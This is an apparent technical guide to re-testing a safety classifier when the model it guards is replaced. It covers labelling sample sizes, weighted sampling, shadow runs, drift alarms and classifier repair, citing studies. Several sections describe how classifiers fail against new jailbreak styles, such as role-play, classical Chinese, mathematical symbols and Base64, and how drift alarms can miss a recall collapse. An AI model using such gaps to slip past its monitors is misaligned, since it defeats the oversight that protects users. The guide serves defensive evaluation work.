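Stored prompts show how the successor handles the requests that users already send, but not what happens when it uses an ability the old model lacked. If the successor can now run code, for example, someone has to write harmful and harmless prompts that lead it to run code. The developer should generate all the outputs with the system prompt, tools and settings that the product will use.

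*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber tests updates to the filter on its customer-facing agents. A new ability in the agent is one of the events that can prompt an update. Each update has to pass on three sets of test examples: clear cases that the filter must never get wrong, attacks and borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. The team also keeps variants of the same attack together, either among the examples used to design a repair or among those used to test it. If the variants were split, the test would partly measure memorization.

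Before calculating any rates, the developer should count the outputs for which the classifier gave no valid verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested three reasoning models as safety monitors with a limit of 16 output tokens. None of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that treats an empty response as a default score would hide this failure.

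### How many outputs to label

The sample size depends on the rate the developer expects, p, and the margin of error they can accept, d. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of items needed is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For recall near 90%, estimated to within 5 percentage points, this gives 139 harmful outputs. To find them, people must also label many harmless ones. The table gives the total number of outputs to label at two harm rates. The lower rate, 1.5%, is that of Qwen 2.5 14B in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

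| What to measure | Margin | Items needed | Outputs to label if 3.66% are harmful | Outputs to label if 1.5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall near 90% | ±5 points | 139 harmful | 3,800 | 9,300 |
| Recall near 90% | ±3 points | 385 harmful | 10,500 | 25,700 |
| Recall near 80% | ±5 points | 246 harmful | 6,700 | 16,400 |
| False-positive rate near 1% | ±0.2 points | 9,500 harmless | 9,900 | 9,700 |

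If 1.5% of the outputs are harmful, a sample of about 9,700 outputs is large enough to estimate the false-positive rate and to measure recall to within 5 percentage points. At one minute per output, one person would need about 160 hours to label the sample.

These totals assume independent outputs. Ten replies to the same prompt provide less information than ten replies to different prompts, because the classifier will tend to get all the replies to one prompt right or all of them wrong.

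Comparing the classifier's recall on two models takes more labels than measuring it on one. If the recall on each model has a margin of error of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7. A measured drop from 90% to 85% could then be due to chance.

Overall recall can also look good when the classifier misses one category completely. Suppose harmful outputs are spread evenly over 14 categories and recall is 90% in each. If recall in one category fell to zero, overall recall would still be 84%. The developer should therefore collect extra examples for any category or format that the successor's new abilities affect. Even 30 harmful examples of each are enough to detect a collapse, although the margin of error is about 11 points.

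### Finding harmful outputs with fewer labels

Most of the labelling effort goes into harmless outputs, so developers have good reason to look for harmful ones where they are more common, which is called enriched sampling. The outputs that the old classifier flags are an obvious source, but a sample of only those would put recall at 100%, because it excludes the harmful outputs that the classifier missed.

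A developer can use flagged outputs safely by also sampling the rest and weighting each group by its size. Suppose the successor writes 100,000 replies and the old classifier flags 2,000 of them:

| Group | Replies | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Passed | 98,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 294 |

Without weights, the classifier seems to have caught 300 of 306 harmful replies, or 98%, but with weights its recall is 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 294), or 80%.

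The developer labelled 2,500 replies, but the recall estimate depends heavily on the six harmful ones that the classifier passed. Finding six in a sample of 2,000 passed replies is consistent with about 110 to 640 among all the replies it passed, so recall could be between 65% and 92%. Labelling more of the passed replies would narrow that range more than labelling more of the flagged ones.

A second classifier can help by flagging suspicious replies that the old one passed. The developer still has to sample the replies that both passed, because classifiers often share blind spots.

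Enriching the test set with jailbreaks and openly harmful requests yields more harmful replies per label, but it causes a different bias, because those replies may be harder or easier to recognise than the ones in ordinary traffic. Suppose recall is 95% on harmful replies to plain requests and 60% on harmful replies to jailbreaks. If one in five harmful replies in live traffic follows a jailbreak, overall recall is 88%. In a test set where half of them do, it would be 77.5%. The developer should report recall separately for each kind of prompt, or weight each figure by its share of the harmful replies in live traffic if those shares are known.

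A language model can do some of the labelling. At Uber, a stronger model labels examples from live traffic without access to the filter's decisions. People then check the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

### Why public scores can't replace the test

Published benchmarks don't contain the successor's outputs, and a classifier may do much better on those benchmarks than on new material. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts often presented a harmful request as office work or research. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts (91.0%) but scored only 33.8% on the new ones.

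The two sets had different proportions of harmful prompts, which affects accuracy. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. The last two columns of the table show how many harmful prompts each classifier caught, calculated from the paper's totals. These figures are ranges because the paper doesn't give separate results for the ten harmless new prompts.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
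|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop in accuracy for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard reflects worse performance on the new attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, and its accuracy fell because the new set had few harmless prompts for it to pass. Young concludes that all the models did substantially worse on new attacks, but these figures support that for only some of them.

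The large drops could mean that the classifiers had trained on the public prompts, though Young notes that the study can't prove it. The new prompts may instead have been harder, since Young designed them to get past classifiers. The sample was small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and contained no model outputs. Still, the classifiers' ranking on public prompts poorly predicted their ranking on new ones, and a developer choosing by public score would have picked the classifier with the largest drop.

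Scores also vary between public datasets. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three classifiers on 13 datasets of harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. On average, Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46% of the items it should have flagged.

### Running the classifier silently

A test set can miss situations that occur in live use. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) studied upgrades to software components for embodied agents, such as robots. It reports that isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and that the other 40% appeared only when the new component ran silently alongside the live system. The percentages may not carry over to safety classifiers, but some of the faults depended on live timing, which a stored test set can't reproduce.

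Silent running is awkward when the guarded model is changing, because users aren't yet receiving the successor's replies. The developer can send copies of some live prompts to the successor, discard its replies after the classifier has scored them, and keep serving users with the old model. This shows only how the successor answers the next message, because users never see its reply and so can't follow it up or try to get round a refusal. To cover longer conversations, the developer can release the successor to a small share of users with the classifier switched on. Uber also goes from silent running to limited enforcement before a full release, and restores the previous version if something goes wrong.

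Silent running can limit the false-positive rate without any labels. If a share h of the outputs is harmful, then

share flagged = h × recall + (1 − h) × false-positive rate

and the false-positive rate can't be higher than the share flagged divided by (1 − h). Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system silently on traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the whole of December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Even if every one of those refusals was a mistake, the false-positive rate was only about 0.05%. To measure a rate that low from labels would take an enormous sample. For a rate of 0.1%, known to within 0.02 points, a developer would need about 96,000 harmless items.

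The share flagged does not measure recall, since a classifier that flagged nothing would have a perfect record by that measure. Pal and colleagues also warn against counting a disagreement between the old and new versions of a filter as an error before someone has checked which version was right.

Privacy rules may forbid people from reading live traffic. Faulkner and colleagues tried to estimate errors under that restriction by having another model predict whether each verdict was correct, using labelled examples from other datasets. For Qwen3Guard, their most accurate version found 61% of the wrong verdicts, and 57% of the verdicts it flagged were in fact wrong. On 7 of the 13 datasets, it did no better than assuming that every verdict was right. When the predictor received only a scrambled numerical fingerprint instead of the text, there was no gain for Qwen3Guard. A developer under such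 rules could use these predictions to look for possible problems, but should measure recall on prompts written for the test or given with users' consent.

### What an automatic alarm can detect

After launch, a developer can monitor the classifier's scores for sudden changes. Leong tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference sample. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two samples at any score s:

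D = max |share of recent scores up to s − share of reference scores up to s|

Each of the 800 runs used one of four classifiers and a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The alarm went off in every run, but in 106 of them it went off before the change or on a matching stream that had no change. Leong counts the other 694, or 86.8%, as valid detections. With the shorter window, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to react.

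On streams with no change, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, mixing ordinary chat with code and creative writing raised the rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm's threshold on similarly mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

The alarm detects a change in the scores, which may be unrelated to the classifier's accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have set it off. A successor model that refuses more often could also set it off.

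The alarm can also fail to go off when recall collapses. Suppose 1.5% of outputs are harmful and the classifier stops catching any of them, while its scores for harmless outputs stay the same. The true difference between the two distributions can be no more than 0.015. In one of Leong's set-ups, the alarm needed a D of 0.187. A developer should therefore label a sample if the alarm goes off after a model change, but shouldn't take the absence of an alarm as evidence that recall has held.

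Monitors that use more than the classifier's score have a similar limit. Sandoval and Topcu used their probes on a classifier's activations to detect new categories of harm. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, but typically only after the new category had reached about 11.5% of traffic.

Leong also tested an automatic correction that starts after an alarm. It gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic, then uses the weighted examples to decide when the classifier should return both labels instead of choosing one. The returned labels are meant to include the right one 90% of the time. For three of the four classifiers, the correction failed without an error message in all three kinds of change tested. The old and new examples were so easy to tell apart that every old example received the same minimum weight. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the rate at which Llama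 Guard 3's returned labels included the right one fell by 71.5 percentage points, and the correction recovered only 1.5.

Compressing the classifier's internal vectors to 32 numbers restored most of the coverage of known jailbreaks for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Leong didn't test this fix on the other kinds of change, so a developer can't yet leave it to run unattended.

### Matching the repair to the failure

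The labelled sample shows what kind of failure has occurred as well as how large it is. The developer should calculate AUROC along with recall and the false-positive rate, and break the results down by category, format and language.

| What the test shows | Likely cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, but precision has moved | Harm has become rarer or more common | None |
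| AUROC is unchanged, but recall and the false-positive rate have both risen or both fallen | The scores have shifted | Reset the threshold |
| Recall is low in one category, format or language and normal elsewhere | The training data lacked such examples | Add harmful and harmless examples of that kind and fine-tune |
| The classifier gives no verdict, or reads only part of the input | It can't read the new medium or length | Convert or split the input, or add a classifier that can read it |
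| The same text now has a different correct label | The definition of harm has changed | Edit the policy if the classifier reads one, or else relabel and retrain |
| AUROC has fallen in most categories | The classifier relied on habits of the old model | Retrain on outputs from the successor and several other models |

Several failures can occur together. A shift in all the scores, for instance, can hide a weakness in one language, so it makes sense to reset the threshold before rechecking the categories. If part of the filter is a probe, the developer should test the probe separately, since refitting it may be the only repair needed.

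The repair also has to be tested, and one that did nothing can pass a small test. Sandoval and Topcu accepted a repair if recall was no more than 5 points below its earlier level and the false-positive rate was no more than 5 points above its earlier level. They measured both on 300 labelled items, which gave recall a standard error of 3 to 7 points. A repair that left recall 5 points below its earlier level would have passed the recall check about half the time. Of the 79 repairs they accepted, 35 had not improved recall on separate items.

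Fine-tuning can improve a classifier's recall but worsen its false-positive rate. In the one case where the same researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, its recall rose by about 6 points, but in four of five attempts it flagged too many harmless items until they refitted the probes. A developer who fine-tunes a classifier without such probes should at least set its threshold again.

### Adding new cases without losing old ones

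Fine-tuning a classifier on new examples can make it forget old ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by changing few of the classifier's weights. The classifier, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of its training examples and learns from prompts that are unusually far away. In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts, it achieved an F1 of 0.961 at identifying the jailbreaks as unfamiliar.

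The team then trained the classifier on ten kinds of jailbreak, one prompt at a time. It typically reached its best recall on held-out examples after two updates. Median recall on the new attacks was 100% whether they used LoRA or updated all the weights, but F1 on ordinary prompts was higher with LoRA (0.852, compared with 0.800).

Every jailbreak in the updates and in the held-out tests was harmful. A classifier that learned to flag anything written in Base64, a way of encoding text, would have scored 100% on that attack. The results therefore don't show how many false alarms the updates caused on harmless messages in the new formats.

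Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a different approach at the Chinese security company Sangfor. Their system updates a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters in these steps:

1. People confirm that the classifier has missed a new attack or a new kind of harm, and supply at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless.
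3. The current classifier judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that it ever got wrong or was unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
4. The system trains a new classifier from the original base model, using these examples and those kept from all earlier rounds.
5. It releases the new classifier if F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 0.90, it generates new data. In the remaining cases, it tries a round of reinforcement learning.

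The table follows six threats through six rounds of updates.

| Threat | F1 before any updates | F1 after its own round | F1 after all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 0.727 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| Misinformation about territory | 0.216 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.610 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Help with gambling | 0.524 | 0.986 | 0.982 |
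| Role-play | 0.841 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Requests hidden in mathematical symbols | 0.580 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The classifier performed almost as well on earlier threats as before, and its F1 on six general benchmarks ended between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than at the start. A round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when people did the work. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little online text, because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language.

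In the gambling round, training on only difficult examples gave an F1 of 0.901, compared with 0.986 when the system also kept some easy ones. A developer who fine-tunes only on the old classifier's mistakes could therefore lose accuracy on cases that classifier used to get right.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on the threats they studied. Its F1 was only 0.188 on misinformation about territory. The prompts looked ordinary, so AdaptiveGuard never marked them as unfamiliar or learned from them.

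Both studies added new requests from users without replacing the guarded model, so it is still unknown how well their methods would work on a successor's outputs. With the AdaptiveGuard method, harmful replies that look ordinary would never trigger an update, as with the misinformation. The method could also fail if a new writing style made nearly all the replies look unfamiliar. Most of them would be harmless, but a system that treated unfamiliar replies as harmful would learn to block them.

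The Sangfor method looks easier to adapt, because it uses both harmful and harmless examples and people confirm each problem first. But other language models write its examples, so a developer with a new guarded model would want to include that model's replies in the training data. The developer would also need people to label at least the test set.

### A worked decision

This example and its figures are invented. A company wants to replace the model behind its English chat assistant. The new model writes more directly and can also answer in Spanish. It still reads and writes only text and has no new tools, and the definition of harm is unchanged. The filter is a text classifier with no probe. On the old model, it had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1.0%.

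Before testing, the company sets a minimum measured recall of 85% and a maximum false-positive rate of 1.2% for each language.

It collects 10,000 English replies to stored prompts, and people find that 150 are harmful. It has no stored Spanish prompts, so native speakers write some, many of them deliberately harmful. Of the 4,000 Spanish replies, 120 are harmful.

| Successor's replies | Recall | False-positive rate |
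|---|---|---|
| English, old threshold | 95% (143 of 150) | 3.0% (296 of 9,850) |
| English, new threshold | 89% (134 of 150) | 1.1% (52 of 4,925) |
| Spanish, new threshold | 55% (66 of 120) | 1.0% (39 of 3,880) |
| Spanish, translated into English first | 82% (98 of 120) | 1.4% (54 of 3,880) |

In English, both rates have risen and AUROC is still 0.99, so the scores have shifted upwards. The company sets a new threshold using half of the harmless replies and checks it on the other half. Recall is now 89%, give or take 5 points. True recall could be slightly below the limit, but the company had agreed to decide by the measured figure.

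The new threshold doesn't help in Spanish. To catch 85% of the harmful Spanish replies, the company would have to lower it until the classifier flagged 14% of the harmless ones. Translating the replies first comes closer but misses both limits. The company decides to launch in English only and fine-tune the classifier for Spanish.

Before the launch, the company sends copies of 200,000 live English prompts to the successor and runs the classifier silently on the replies. The classifier flags 4,800 of them, or 2.4%. The flag rate alone is too high to show that the false-positive rate is within the limit, so reviewers label 400 of the flagged replies and find that 175 are harmless. This suggests about 2,100 false alarms in total, a rate of 1.1%. The reviewers also label 3,000 of the replies that the classifier passed and find five harmful ones, which share no subject or format. The company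 releases the successor to 5% of its users for a week, then to everyone.

For Spanish, people label another 3,000 replies from the successor. The company trains the classifier on these and its old training data, sets the threshold again, and tests it on a fresh Spanish sample and on the English replies. Recall is 88% in both languages and the false-positive rate is 1.1%. After another silent run, this time on Spanish prompts from volunteers, the company replaces the old classifier and enables Spanish.
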